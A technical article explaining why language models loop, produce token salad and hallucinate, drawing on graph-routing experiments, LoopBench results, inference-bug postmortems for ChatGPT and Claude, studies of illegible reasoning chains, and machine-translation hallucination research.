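The student thus gives the circular step the same probability p as its teacher, but divides the probability of progress evenly among n candidates. Greedy decoding picks the circular step when p > (1 − p)/n, or n > (1 − p)/p. If p = 0.3, n must exceed 2.33, so three candidates are enough.

| Candidate steps (n) | Probability of each | Probability of the circular step | Greedy choice |
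|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | correct step |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | one of the two candidates |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.30 | circular step |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.30 | circular step |

With five candidates, a model sampling at a temperature of 1 steps forward 70 per cent of the time, but four out of five of those steps are wrong. This may be why raising the temperature can end a loop without making the model much better at the problem.

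The derivation assumes that the student can't distinguish the candidates at all. Pipis and colleagues expect weaker hedging of the same kind when the student can distinguish them only poorly, either because it is too small or because training failed to find the right solution.

Some loops don't fit this account. Phi-4-reasoning looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. It often found and presented the answer, then kept repeating that it would give the answer in plain text. These loops came from trouble stopping and had little to do with the mathematics.

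### A graph with one hard choice

Pipis and colleagues tested the mechanism on a task where they knew the right probabilities. They trained small transformers to find routes through graphs. In each graph, the start node connects to a junction with five branches, and the goal is at the end of one branch. The model receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of the graph's connections, and has to write a route.

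The training examples are walks that move towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and return to the start with probability 0.3. Returning is easy to learn, and so is following a branch, because each node on it has only one way forward. The junction is hard because the model has to identify which of the five branches contains the goal. If it can't, the derivation predicts that it will assign a probability of 0.14 to each branch and 0.30 to going back.

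A model with 85 million parameters behaved much as predicted. Under greedy decoding, it often moved back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.5 per cent of cases. Choosing a branch at random would succeed in 20 per cent. At higher temperatures the model looped much less, but its accuracy rose only to about 20 per cent. When the branches were shorter, the same network could learn which one to take, and it hardly looped and was nearly always right.

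In another version, the training walks sometimes explored wrong branches. At a temperature of 1, a model trained on these walks reached the goal 72 per cent of the time, but its routes averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

Real chains of thought are harder to analyse because nobody can list every possible next step. Pipis and colleagues returned to the problem about pairing letters and cut the smaller student model's text where its final loop began. In five continuations from that point, the student looped every time and the larger teacher model never did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and asked GPT-5 to look for key insights. GPT-5 found them in 34 of the teacher's continuations but in only one of the student's. This fits the idea that the student gives too little probability to useful steps, though it doesn't show that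 hedging is the reason.

However, a better model doesn't always escape the loop. In another problem, about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, the student kept listing the same few sums. The teacher continued from that point, with a long stretch of the student's confused and repetitive text in its input, and got stuck in the same loop in all five attempts.

### Making the same mistake again

A model can also loop when its learning errors are small. In a second graph experiment, each training walk followed a randomly chosen branch to its end and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, but gave some branches slightly higher probabilities than others.

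The most probable option was the same in 80 per cent of consecutive visits to the junction, so greedy decoding kept entering the same wrong branches and found the goal in only 44 per cent of cases. If those preferences had changed at random between visits, greedy decoding would have tried different branches and found the goal after five visits on average. Sampling found the goal in about 99 per cent of cases, since such small preferences have little effect on a random choice.

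Some of the bias was present regardless of which branch the model had just followed. The second most probable option stayed the same in 60 per cent of consecutive visits, although greedy decoding did not take it. Copying its own earlier choice could explain why the model's most probable option stayed the same, but not why the second did.

Changing the training data removed these loops. Pipis and colleagues lowered the probability of each branch that a training walk had already visited by 0.1 and gave the difference to the unvisited branches. The model trained on this data never entered the same branch twice under greedy decoding, and it always found the goal.

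Adding a little repetition to the data had the opposite effect. In the first graph task, which had a hard choice at the junction, the researchers replaced one training walk in a thousand with a walk that only moved between the start and the junction. With these walks in the data, the model's probability of going back rose towards 1 in most cases as a loop continued, whereas it did not climb without them. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns to the start rose from 6 to 34.

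This experiment connects the data explanation with self-reinforcement. A few looping examples barely change how a model begins a text, but the model learns from them that a loop, once started, usually continues. Large models may learn this from the small amount of looping text on the web, or they may apply the general copying ability of their induction heads.

### LoopBench

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a test meant to provoke loops in reasoning models. Its 700 tasks are divided equally among seven kinds. Three kinds require long arithmetic (square roots, long division and Newton's method), and four require long chains of logic (the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, route planning and puzzles about what each person knows). The instructions tell the model to write out every step.

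The researchers distinguish number loops, in which a sequence of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which the model repeats one or more sentences. They ran open models with a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.9 and a repetition penalty of 1.1, and commercial models at their default settings.

| Model | Number loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
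| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, thinking on | 18.6% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking on | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking on | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Number loops occurred in every type of model, while statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. Even the best commercial models of 2025 looped in about 5 per cent of tasks. Raising the temperature reduced looping but did not eliminate it. The 7B DeepSeek model, for example, looped in 92 per cent of tasks at a temperature of 0.1 and in 19 per cent at 1.0.

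These rates are weak evidence of how often the models loop on ordinary questions. On AIME 2025, none of the models looped on more than three of the 30 problems at the settings in the table.

Some of the published sample tasks are also flawed. One asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and if each zero is one token, the scoring rule counts that answer as a number loop. (Duan and colleagues state that they capped the precision at 500 digits, so this task may be an exception.)

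Another task is to find the shortest route from (0,0,0,0) to (9,9,9,9) in a four-dimensional grid, changing one coordinate by 1 at each move. The route must avoid every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3, except the two ends. Each move changes the sum by 1, so every route has to pass through a point where the sum is 3, and there is no solution.

The sample puzzle about knowledge contradicts itself. Sixteen logicians, each with a number, stand in a square grid. Each can see the other numbers in their row and knows that every row adds up to 50, so each could find their own number by subtraction. Yet the puzzle says that nobody can for 35 rounds.

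A model should be able to report that a task is impossible, so looping is still a failure. But in these cases, even a well-trained model could not find a correct step toward solving the task.

### From impasse to repetition

Duan and colleagues found that statement loops usually begin when the model can't find a solution but doesn't stop. It writes sentence after sentence beginning with "But" or "Wait", each starting another attempt. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 non-looping responses, these words were most frequent just before the repetition began, and they received an unusually large share of attention.

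The researchers consider this shift in attention a key cause of the loops. The evidence doesn't settle this, because a stuck model will write "Wait" more often whether or not the word makes looping more likely.

They also examined whether the content repeats before the wording does. They averaged the model's internal vectors for each sentence, then used these averages to sort the sentences into 200 groups of similar ones. In the looping responses they plotted, the text first cycled through the same few groups with varied wording, and later repeated exactly. This is the same change from a soft loop to a tight one that occurred in the letter-pairing problem.

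Number loops begin differently. Long calculations can produce long runs of the same digits, which soon fill the recent text and reinforce themselves.

Once a loop has begun, a common attention pattern helps sustain it. Models attend mostly to the first few tokens of a text and to the most recent ones, which produces a V shape when plotted. This is usually harmless, but in a loop the recent text consists of copies, so the model attends mainly to its own repetition. Duan and colleagues measured this pattern in two models without altering it, so experiments that delete the copies from a model's cache are better evidence that attention to them helps sustain the loop.

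Inserting the instruction "Conclude now and provide the answer." interrupted some loops. When it was inserted after three repetitions of a statement, the 7B DeepSeek model finished its chain of thought within 4,000 tokens in 80 per cent of cases. For number loops, the figure was 62 per cent. The answer may still be wrong when the model finishes, particularly if the task has no solution.

### Do larger models loop less?

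Duan and colleagues report no significant link between a model's size and its tendency to loop, but Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in the same family looped less. With greedy decoding, the DeepSeek-distilled Qwen models looped in 76 per cent of responses at 1.5 billion parameters, 49 per cent at 7 billion and 37 per cent at 32 billion.

Counting number loops and statement loops separately removes much of the disagreement. In the LoopBench results, statement loops were rarer in larger models in both the DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Number loops were more common in larger Qwen3 models and showed no steady trend with size in the DeepSeek models. Adding the two types together hides the decline in statement loops. AIME problems rarely require hundreds of digits, so the loops that Pipis and colleagues counted were probably mostly repeated statements.

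Comparing models from different families also obscures the effect of size, because differences in training can evidently outweigh it. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B looped in 15 per cent of LoopBench tasks, while the older 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which is four times as large, looped in 50 per cent.

The graph task provides a cleaner test because Pipis and colleagues could change the network's size while keeping the training data the same. On graphs with short branches, a one-layer model returned to the start 53 times on average under greedy decoding, a two-layer model 10 times and a twelve-layer model never.

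*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found that larger models looped less in their failed attempts at AIME 2025. Here a loop means returning repeatedly to a line of reasoning that the model has already rejected. The paper counted loops only in failed attempts because larger models solve more problems, and might loop less simply because they have fewer opportunities to get stuck.

Large models can still fall into loops. Li and colleagues found that repetition in the OPT family fell steeply up to 6.7 billion parameters and only slowly after that, and the 66-billion-parameter model was still highly repetitive. In the newer Gemma 4 family, only the two largest models fell into endless self-correction on hard lists, which Lazaridis and colleagues compare to circular reasoning. How hard a question is for the model probably matters more than size alone.

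The absolute rates in these studies are not comparable. Pipis and colleagues used no repetition penalty and defined a loop strictly. When they relaxed the definition to 10 tokens appearing 10 times, the rate for QwQ-32B rose from 4 to 49 per cent. Nearly all the extra cases they inspected were false alarms, such as a mathematical expression that the solution needed repeatedly.

### Training models not to loop

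In 2026, several teams tried to remove loops by further training. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two ways of rewarding Qwen3-8B. Loops appeared in 48.1 per cent of 960 attempts at AIME 2025 problems when training scored the whole answer, and in 26.5 per cent when it scored each step separately. Rewarding a completed step may make the model less likely to go back over it.

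The looping rate before this training was 56.8 per cent, but under a loose definition that counted any answer with more than 20 self-correcting phrases or a repeated step heading. The original model's "looping" answers were correct more often than its others (25.9 compared with 16.1 per cent), so many of them were probably not failures.

*DeLoop* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions, and uses an agent's own repeated actions as training examples. The original Qwen3-8B repeated the same action 15.6 per cent of the time at 250 points where a loop had occurred in unfamiliar tasks, compared with 6.0 per cent for the trained version. Directly penalising repeated actions during training worked about as well, at 5.6 per cent.

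*Jais 3* (2026) describes six models built mainly for Arabic, with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. Their developers collected looping texts from each model and found the token where each loop began. They then trained the model to favor other tokens that already had a reasonable probability at that point. This resembles the earlier experiment that replaced two tokens at the start of a loop, but it changes the model instead of its output. The developers trained all six models this way, so they evidently did not expect size alone to prevent loops.

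## Token salad and what produces it

Most remedies for loops make other tokens more likely to be picked. If a remedy is too strong, the software starts picking tokens that don't fit, and the output turns into token salad. The next token in an established loop is almost certain, so entropy is close to zero, whereas in token salad the software usually keeps picking tokens that the model gave a low probability.

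*Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) has examples of repetition and nonsense from language models at different temperatures. The low-temperature text repeats "The number of schools in the United States", while the high-temperature text includes the words "detached speeches tailor hello cellular networks early Symbol".

### Measuring surprise

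The surprise of a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about 10 bits. Entropy is the expected surprise of a token drawn from the model's distribution, so it doesn't depend on which token is actually chosen. Surprise can therefore be high even when entropy is almost zero, for example if faulty software picks a very improbable token.

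In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) gave the smallest GPT-2 model a passage about Claude Shannon and Alan Turing meeting in 1943 and compared its 200-token continuations with the original text. The last column of the table converts the average surprise back into a probability.

| Continuation | Average surprise (bits) | Equivalent probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, top-p 0.4 | 1.47 | 36% |
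| Human original | 5.29 | 2.6% |
| GPT-2, no truncation | 6.34 | 1.2% |

With top-p sampling at 0.4, the model repeated a sentence about Turing's work on a cipher. Without truncation, its output moved from Shannon to the Birmingham police and then to "Jim Gilmore and its wife".

The human text is much closer to the incoherent sample than to the loop. It contains names such as Hendrik Wade Bode, which a small model can't predict but which are correct. Low surprise is therefore a fairly good sign of a loop, while high surprise could mean either nonsense or information. (These are single samples from an old model, and a newer one would find the human text less surprising.)

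Basu and colleagues also generated ten texts of 900 tokens at each of several truncation settings. With strict truncation, average surprise fell as the texts grew longer, and they became more repetitive, which the researchers call the "boredom trap". With very loose truncation, surprise rose and the texts became less coherent, which they call the "confusion trap".

### How one bad draw leads to others

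Suppose unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 2 per cent at each step. A 100-token answer then has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), even though each may be extremely improbable. If 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the 2 per cent equally, each has a probability of less than one in a million.

Once the software has picked such a token, the model has to continue from it. If "lunch" appears in the middle of a sentence about Canberra's parliament, the text no longer resembles much of the model's training data, so its next predictions are likely to put more probability on unsuitable tokens.

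Whether the nonsense spreads depends on how many further bad tokens each one causes. In the example, an answer of 100 tokens contains two on average. If each leads directly to m more, the total approaches

2 × (1 + m + m² + …) = 2/(1 − m),

provided that m is below 1 and the text is long enough for the effects to play out. The total is 4 when m is 0.5 and 20 when m is 0.9. At m = 1 the sum has no limit. This is the arithmetic of an epidemic, and it may explain why a stray Tibetan token can leave one model's chain of thought intact while another model's text falls apart.

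Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them*, followed this process over very long texts by having two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini, continue the opening of *Moby-Dick* without truncation. At a temperature of 2.8, Phi wrote phrases such as "held in trust as old, well wizdom" near the start, and by position 9,794 the text had broken up into stray letters, brackets and punctuation. At a temperature of 1, Phi's sentences were still readable at about the same position.

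At moderate temperatures, some of the long texts recovered from gibberish to readable prose and then decayed again. This can happen because an improbable token is sometimes, by luck, a sensible one, and a few sensible tokens give the model better text to continue.

At a temperature of 0.1, Qwen instead cycled through a list of things being devoured (a man, a whale, a ship). Mikhaylovskiy puts the end of this cycling at about 0.8 in both models and compares the change to a phase transition, like ice melting. But he tested temperatures 0.3 apart, so the data can't show how abrupt the change is between 0.7 and 1.

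*Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes began producing nonsense at the same temperature. Below that temperature, they produced meaningful text. A decoding setting can therefore cause token salad in an undamaged model.

### Cutting off the tail

Many tokens have tiny probabilities that the model has estimated poorly. Basu and colleagues call these tokens an "unreliable tail", and researchers introduced truncation to deal with them. Top-k sampling, an early alternative to top-p, keeps a fixed number k of the most probable tokens.

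If the unsuitable tokens, which hold 2 per cent of the probability, are the least probable ones, top-p sampling with p at 0.98 or lower removes them all. With p at 0.99, about half of that 2 per cent remains, and the chance of at least one unsuitable token in 100 is still 64 per cent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives 0.99 or 0.999 as the typical setting for its Claude models. Settings this high make sense only if the model puts well under 2 per cent of the probability on unsuitable tokens.

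Stricter truncation would exclude more low-probability tokens, but it would also leave the model stuck in more repetition loops. Raising the temperature to escape a loop then makes unsuitable tokens possible again.

Mirostat, which Basu and colleagues propose, is meant to avoid both failures by adjusting truncation during generation. The user sets a target surprise, and the program compares each token's surprise with that target. If the surprise was too high, the program samples from fewer candidates at the next step, and if it was too low, from more.

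In a test with 43 raters, texts with an average surprise of 3 bits scored best for fluency, coherence and overall quality, and more than half the raters mistook them for human writing. The choice of target surprise matters. In the published sample with a target of 1.8 bits, the statement that a group of cryptographers would conduct the project appears twice in a row. Repetition of longer phrases almost disappeared above about 3 bits, regardless of the sampling method.

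### ChatGPT and Claude on faulty software

A model with good weights and sensible settings can still produce nonsense if the software running it has a bug. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users answers that made no sense. OpenAI attributed this to a bug introduced by an optimisation (*Unexpected responses from ChatGPT*, 2024). The inference kernels, small programs that carry out the model's calculations, produced incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics processors.

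OpenAI also explained the fault more simply, saying the model "chose slightly wrong numbers" when selecting tokens. Each token has a number in the vocabulary, and neighbouring numbers often belong to unrelated tokens, so a slightly wrong number could produce a different word. The statement doesn't make clear whether the error affected these numbers or the scores used to choose between tokens.

According to the status page, engineers identified the issue seven minutes after opening the investigation, and ChatGPT was operating normally about seven hours later. A repair that quick is very unlikely to have involved retraining the model, so the weights were presumably sound throughout.

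Anthropic described three bugs that affected Claude in August and early September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers, which lowered the quality of the answers. The other two interfered with how the model chose tokens, in nearly opposite ways.

In late August, a misconfiguration on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. A user writing in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. Truncation offers little protection against such a bug because it removes only low-probability tokens, and the bug had given the wrong tokens high probabilities.

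The other bug could remove the most probable token before the software chose one. Anthropic had first seen this in December 2024. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit ones, so they could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it when they rewrote the code in August 2025. That exposed a deeper fault, in which a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results.

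Losing the top token does the most harm when the model is most confident. Suppose the model has just written "Can" and gives "berra" a probability of 0.99. If "berra" disappears, the software has to choose from the tokens that share the remaining 1 per cent, and the word will almost certainly come out wrong, even though the model's distribution had very low entropy and favoured the correct token.

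This fault was hard to find because the same prompt might succeed once and fail the next time. It appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), and it could change when engineers turned on debugging tools.

Anthropic's tests also missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. In terms of the epidemic example, m was small, so each bad token did limited damage and a benchmark score may barely move even while users are seeing Thai characters. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters and replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

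### Grok in August 2026

xAI's chatbot Grok produced some of the clearest recent examples of token salad, and the public explanation for it was much thinner. A user who asked for a PDF received several paragraphs beginning "match it without and your they and two for planets". The American Bazaar, in *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026), dates the first reports to 19 August, in the Grok Lite version. It found no similar reports from Grok accounts within the social network X.

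A public reply called the output a "rare temporary generation glitch", said that the status page showed no incidents, and advised users to start a fresh chat or regenerate the answer. According to Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time*, the reply came from Grok's official account in response to a user's complaint, though the American Bazaar treats it as a company statement. Chatbots are unreliable sources on their own malfunctions, so the reply is weak evidence of what went wrong.

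The reply, whoever wrote it, gave no cause for the fault, which could have been in the weights, the sampling settings or the servers. TechCrunch, which first reported the problem, could not reproduce it. A clean status page doesn't rule out a server fault, since a server can return nonsense without any interruption of service.

If both versions used the same model, the absence of reports from X would suggest that the weights weren't the cause, but it's unclear from the coverage whether the model was the same. Some users said that the gibberish continued after they refreshed the page. Refreshing usually reloads the same conversation, including the nonsense already in it, so either that nonsense or a persistent fault could have caused more gibberish. Asking the same question in a fresh chat would have been a better test.

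### Penalties that rule out the right word

A repetition penalty can, by design, make software reject the right token. Lazaridis and colleagues applied a multiplicative penalty of 1.30 to Gemma 4 E4B, one of the models that looped on lists, and asked it to write a program in Rust. In 22 of 30 attempts, the syntax became increasingly broken until the output reached the length limit.

In one example, the model correctly used the Rust command `writeln!` on the first lines, then switched to `writable!`, which does not exist. It also replaced `stdout()` with `cout`, a name from C++. The penalty had lowered the correct tokens' scores, so similar tokens took their place.

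The model also garbled ordinary English, turning "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". English has other ways to phrase a refusal, although the model didn't use one here. In contrast, a program usually has to repeat a name exactly.

The code was normal without a penalty or with a penalty of 1.15, so the model could evidently write it. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma model showed no such damage in the Rust tests, even at 1.30. Lazaridis and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on how much higher the correct token scores than the alternatives. If so, the larger model could still fail on other prompts.

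Basu and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in GPT-2. They tried repetition penalties of up to 20, and whenever repetition fell close to zero, average surprise was high.

### Unreadable chains of thought

Training can also produce strange text, most visibly in reasoning models. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its chain of thought. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *The unintelligibility is ours* doubts that such phrases are an efficient private language, since there would be little reason to repeat a word in an efficient language. The commenter suggests that o3's style drifted because nothing in training rewarded it for sounding human.

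*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why a model's chain of thought could become unreadable. Earlier training relied mostly on text that people had written or rated. Reasoning models also go through a lot of outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final answer however the model reached it. An unreadable chain of thought then gets the same reward as a readable one, so odd habits can survive if they don't hurt the model's answers.

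If training produced o3's odd words, they are an exception to the usual contrast between token salad and loops. The model would have learned to give "disclaim" a high probability in that context, even though the word surprises a reader, so lowering the temperature or truncating the distribution would not remove it.

A prominent example of unreadable reasoning turned out to have a different cause, at least in large part. In late 2025, a researcher who writes as Jozdien published *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which included examples of gibberish from DeepSeek's open model R1. The tests used 100 hard science questions, with three attempts at each, and GPT-4o scored how hard each chain of thought was to read.

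Jozdien used a copy of R1 hosted by the company Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist ran the same code with another host, Novita.

| Host of R1 | Average illegibility score | Chains scoring 7 or more | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. No chain from Novita scored above 5, and nostalgebraist found none of them meaningfully illegible. Both hosts appear to have used compressed 8-bit weights, so compression alone probably doesn't explain the gap. No official DeepSeek version of R1 was available for comparison, but Novita's copy also gave far fewer wrong answers, which suggests that Targon's was the damaged one. Jozdien found this convincing and conceded that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence.

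Before the second run, the gibberish seemed to come from R1's training. But faulty software can evidently produce much the same text even when the weights are fine, and so can a high temperature. Reading the output is not enough to tell these causes apart.

### Whether the nonsense does any work

An unreadable chain of thought might still help a model reach its answer. In the Targon data, about 70 per cent of the most illegible chains ended in a wrong answer. Hard questions could produce both the gibberish and the errors, so nostalgebraist compared the hosts Targon and Novita on the questions where Targon's text was least legible. Targon's answers were wrong 78 per cent of the time and Novita's 48 per cent.

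The comparison controls for difficulty but probably exaggerates the gap. The questions were selected because Targon's attempts had gone badly, so some improvement would be likely on any second try. A damaged copy of the model might also reason and write worse without the bad writing causing the bad reasoning.

Jozdien objects that illegible reasoning could be worse than legible reasoning but still better than none. A separate test in the paper, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. On individual questions, the correlation was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

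Two experiments would separate these claims. One would keep only readable chains and see whether accuracy rose. The other would stop each chain where it became unreadable and ask the model for an answer. If accuracy fell, the unreadable part had helped the model answer. nostalgebraist suspects that the gibberish from Targon did not help even in this way, but did not test it.

It is also uncertain how common unreadable reasoning is. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, another LessWrong post, describes difficulty reproducing it in open models and problems with using AI models as judges. Jozdien had received similar feedback that the grader marked some reasoning chains as illegible when they were only hard to follow.

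Emmons and Zimmermann (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, scored chains of thought for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether they contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. On difficult benchmarks, the chains of thought from several leading models scored high. The judge was again an AI model, though the researchers first checked that it responded sensibly to chains they had deliberately degraded.

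Readable text isn't necessarily useful to the model. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), says that chains of thought improve accuracy but don't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much individual reasoning steps affected the answer, then tested whether that effect could be judged from the text alone. It could be judged reasonably well for incorrect responses and hardly at all for correct ones. If it is that hard to judge the importance of a clear step by reading it, then looking like nonsense is only weak evidence that a step has no effect on the answer.

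## What strange inputs do to the output

Sampling settings and faulty software can spoil the answer to an ordinary question. Other failures are caused by the input, such as a misspelt sentence, a word that rarely appeared in the training data, or one word repeated a thousand times.

A single explanation might cover all of these. If the input gives no usable guidance, the model can draw only on its own output and what it has learned about which words are common. It should then copy itself or write text that was frequent in its training data.

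For example, a translation system estimates P(y | x), the probability of the translation y given the source sentence x. If x contains no information about y, the best estimate is P(y), the probability of y as a sentence in the target language, regardless of x.

### Small changes and unrelated translations

Translation is a good test because the source sentence largely determines the correct output. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) reported that translation systems could produce text "completely untethered from the source material", and that such cases were easy to find. *Rare but Severe Neural Machine Translation Errors Induced by Minimal Deletion* (Shi, Grissom and Trinh, 2022) showed that deleting a single character from the source could cause severe errors in translation between Chinese and English.

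*Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) describes an English-to-Chinese system that correctly translated a passage about Republicans abroad and the value of each vote. When a few letters were missing, so that the passage began "Repulicans Abroad ar not runing", the system wrote that administrators may keep or delete any comment under their control. This reads like a notice from a web forum, which fits the idea that the model falls back on common text.

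Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that some sentences are so fragile because the model has memorised them. They trained ten German–English systems on different random parts of a collection of 160,000 sentence pairs. A pair's memorisation value is the average quality of its translation by systems trained on it, minus the average quality by systems that were not.

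The researchers then put one common word in front of each of the 100 most memorised sentences, trying 30 words in turn. For 51 of the sentences, at least one word produced an unrelated translation. This happened to only one of 100 other sentences chosen at random. The gap shrank to 8 against 4 under a stricter measure of quality, which counted only a perfect match with the reference translation.

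A memorised sentence may work like a password, so that one extra word spoils the match. But some of the most memorised pairs were odd to begin with, such as "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", translated as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", so they may be fragile for other reasons.

### How bad training pairs produce each type

Raunak and colleagues divide hallucinations on unaltered sentences into two types. A detached hallucination is fluent but has nothing to do with the source sentence. An oscillatory hallucination is an inadequate translation that repeats a phrase in a loop, often a short one. In one case, a model translated a German sentence about producing 30 million pizzas as a rambling sentence that kept returning to where "the us" had been.

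To see where the types come from, the researchers added 21,000 wrong sentence pairs, in four patterns, to the 160,000 good ones. They then had each system translate the same 21 German sentences.

| Wrong pairs added | Hallucinations (of 21) | Loops | Exact copies of a training sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 21,000 sources, each with its own unrelated translation | 7 | 0 | 0 |
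| 21 translations, each paired with 1,000 different sources | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 21 sources, each paired with 1,000 different translations | at least 16 | 16 | 0 |

In the fourth pattern, each of the 21 sources had one wrong translation, repeated 1,000 times. The system learned these and reproduced them perfectly.

Falling back on frequent text explains the middle of this table well. A system trained on the same English sentence as the translation of 1,000 unrelated source sentences learns that it is a good guess for almost any input. Given a German sentence about an unpleasant situation, one such system produced a football player's statement about a victory.

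The loops also fit this explanation. When a source has 1,000 unrelated translations, the best training can do is give each a probability of about 1/1,000, so the source no longer narrows down the output and P(y | x) becomes roughly P(y). The system is then much like a model continuing open-ended text, where choosing the most probable words often leads to repetition. Raunak and colleagues suggest that such pairs make the part of the system that writes the output unstable, but they leave a proper test to others.

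The perfectly learned wrong translations are hallucinations by any definition, but the system has learned a specific wrong answer for each source rather than falling back on something.

The experiment shows that a pattern of noise can cause loops, but it doesn't show that such noise causes most of them. The looping system had trained on the same sentences that made it loop, and it scored no worse than the clean system on ordinary test sentences. In the opposite direction, from English to German, 10 of 21 sentences looped and the number of exact copies fell to two.

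### Loops and fluent errors in larger systems

Such failures are rare in clean text. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) picked 3,415 suspicious translations from about 1.3 million German–English ones and asked professional translators to label them. They labelled 294 as hallucinations, of which 86 were oscillatory, 118 had no connection with the source, and 90 kept some link to it. In one of those 90, a complaint about the price of bus tickets in Stockholm became a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm.

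A sentence about opening the windows of a room to enjoy the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." This output and the Stockholm sentence sound like hotel reviews, which again suggests common training text. In one oscillatory example, a model defined a philosophical term as "the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia".

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) studied three M2M models, which translate between 100 languages and have up to 12 billion parameters. For languages with little training data, the models hallucinated in 11 to 15 per cent of translations to or from English on average. For the languages with the most data, the rate never exceeded 0.025 per cent.

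Loops made up most of the hallucinations for languages with moderate or large amounts of data, while detached text was more common for languages with little data. This counts against Ivgi and colleagues' claim that repetition is the simplest fallback, which implies that models should loop most in the languages with the least data. The objection isn't decisive, because total hallucination rates were so much higher for those languages that loops may have been more frequent there too, even as a smaller share.

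There is good evidence that some of the detached text came straight from the training data. Several M2M models produced the same offensive sentences for unrelated sources, and Guerreiro and colleagues found exact matches in the web data used to build the training set. Switching to another model of the same family, trained on the same data, also fixed detached hallucinations less often than loops, so loops probably depend more on chance during generation.

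When they tested ChatGPT in March 2023, misspellings and other small changes sometimes made it answer in the wrong language, add extra text or refuse to translate, but never made it loop. Other language models do loop. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that 60 to 80 per cent of one model's translation hallucinations were oscillatory, meaning that they repeated words or phrases. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) quotes an output that repeats "aspetta", Italian for "wait", dozens of times.

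The 2025 study also found that the source sentence alone rarely explains the failure. Of the 2,178 English sentences that led to hallucinations when translated into Chinese, only 5 to 19 did so for other target languages.

### Does the model stop reading the source?

If a hallucinating translation system were ignoring its input, the source should influence the output less than usual. To test this, Xu and colleagues misspelled words, capitalised them or inserted a token at the start of the sentence, and collected 2,200 cases in which the change turned a reasonable translation into an unrelated one. They then divided the credit for each output token among the source tokens and the earlier output, with the shares adding up to one.

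The source had slightly more influence in the hallucinations than in the good translations, but it was distributed differently. The important source words change as a good translation progresses, whereas in the hallucinations a few source tokens, mostly near the beginning, had most of the influence throughout.

Xu and colleagues compared repetitive hallucinations with fluent ones. They counted an output as repetitive if it had clearly more repeated phrases than its source. The differences from good translations are in standard deviations.

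| Measure | Repetitive hallucinations | Fluent hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source tokens with a large influence | −1.05 | −1.13 |
| How constant the pattern of influence stays | +3.16 | +2.16 |

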